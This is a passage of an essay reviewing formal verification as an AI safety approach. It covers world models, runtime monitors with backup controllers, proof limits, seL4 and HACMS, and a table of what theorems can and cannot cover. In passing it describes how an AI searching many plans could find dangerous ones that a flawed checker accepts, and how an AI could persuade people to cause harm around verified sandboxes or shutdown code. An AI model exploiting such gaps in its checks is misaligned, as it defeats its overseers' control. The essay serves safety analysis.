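An AI might instead learn the model from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and build a simpler, symbolic version that a program can verify. Earlier research has shown that the error in such a simplification can sometimes be measured. But an error rate measured on past situations may not hold in new ones, and an AI that searches for plans can make this worse. If the model wrongly accepts one dangerous plan in 1,000, an AI that tries 10,000 dangerous plans will find about ten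 that pass.

A monitor can limit the damage. Ammann wants software that raises an alarm when incoming observations disagree with the model, and a simple backup controller that can take over. In the hospital, the alarm would go off on the first day that patients needed more than 100 doses, while there might still be time to borrow some. Monitoring helps much less when the first sign of trouble is already a disaster, as it could be with an engineered virus.

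### Definitions, devices and costs

A specification also has to define the harm it rules out. Manipulating a patient is harder to define than running out of medicine. Even when a harm is well defined, people disagree about which risks are acceptable. Ammann hopes to combine their preferences using methods from economics and voting theory. She also suggests limiting how much an AI may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which avoids blaming the AI for harm that would have happened anyway.

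Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that such difficulties are fundamental. One of his results is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem in NP. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an AI has to solve only the cases that people need. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and verifiers still solve many useful cases. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem, because more computing power can't make up for it.

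Even a correct proof about a network may not quite apply to the program that runs it, because computers round numbers. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer can't store 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly. Ladner and colleagues had to fix the software that tests counterexamples, since small differences in rounding can change a borderline case from valid to invalid. Some verifiers allow for rounding, but chips also wear out, and an attacker may tamper with them. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan is more vulnerable to these problems than most, because it relies on hardware to enforce the rules.

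Proofs about devices can still be useful. In the HACMS programme, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, engineers put verified software, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles. According to Ammann, the software held up under sustained attack by professional hackers, even on a manned helicopter. The proofs made one way of attacking the helicopter much harder, though they didn't cover everything that could go wrong with it.

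The objection that proofs take too much work has weakened the most. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In his comment, Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. His first prediction has come true, and the second may be coming true for software, as with the AI-written compression library that de Moura describes. For large neural networks, a better prover may not be enough, because a short proof of the safety claim might not exist.

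Another commenter on Dickson's essay strongly favours programs that carry their own proofs, but called the larger proposals "wildly unrealistic". Hatfield-Dodds also likes verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI, partly because systems limited to what people can verify could not compete.

### From cryptographic code to a harmless AI

The targets can be ranked by how much of what people want to know fits into a theorem. Many of those in this table come from Ammann's list of possible applications:

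| Target | What a theorem can cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic code | The program computes the published function for every input | Whether anyone can break the cipher |
| Operating-system kernels and compilers | The program follows a detailed specification | Mistakes in the specification, faults in the hardware |
| Chips | The design follows its specification | Manufacturing defects, tampering |
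| A trained network on a fixed range of inputs | The output stays within limits | Other inputs, and whether the limits matter |
| Controllers for aircraft or medical devices | Safe behaviour in a model of the physics | Wear, weather and anything else missing from the model |
| Supply chains and hospital triage | Good results under assumptions about demand | How people will actually behave |
| Models of epidemics or the climate | Whether the model is consistent | Whether it is right |
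| "This AI will not harm people" | Separate parts of the claim | Most of the world, and the meaning of "harm" |

A proof can show that a program carries out a cipher correctly, but nobody has proved that any practical cipher is hard to break. Such a proof would also show that P is different from NP, which is still an open problem. People trust ciphers because experts have tried to break them for years and failed.

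Ammann suggests checking models of epidemics and the climate for consistency instead of correctness. Such a check could expose, for example, a model that counts the same patients twice, but a consistent model can still give bad forecasts.

Engineers can prove some parts of the last claim in the table by proving the kinds of claims listed above it, for example by verifying an AI's sandbox or the code that shuts it down. ARIA (2026) makes a similar case for its cybersecurity projects, arguing that attackers would still have other options but defenders could concentrate on those. To conclude that the AI is harmless, someone would also have to argue that the verified parts cover every way it could do harm. An AI that can talk to people could, for example, persuade someone to do harm for it without tampering with any verified program.
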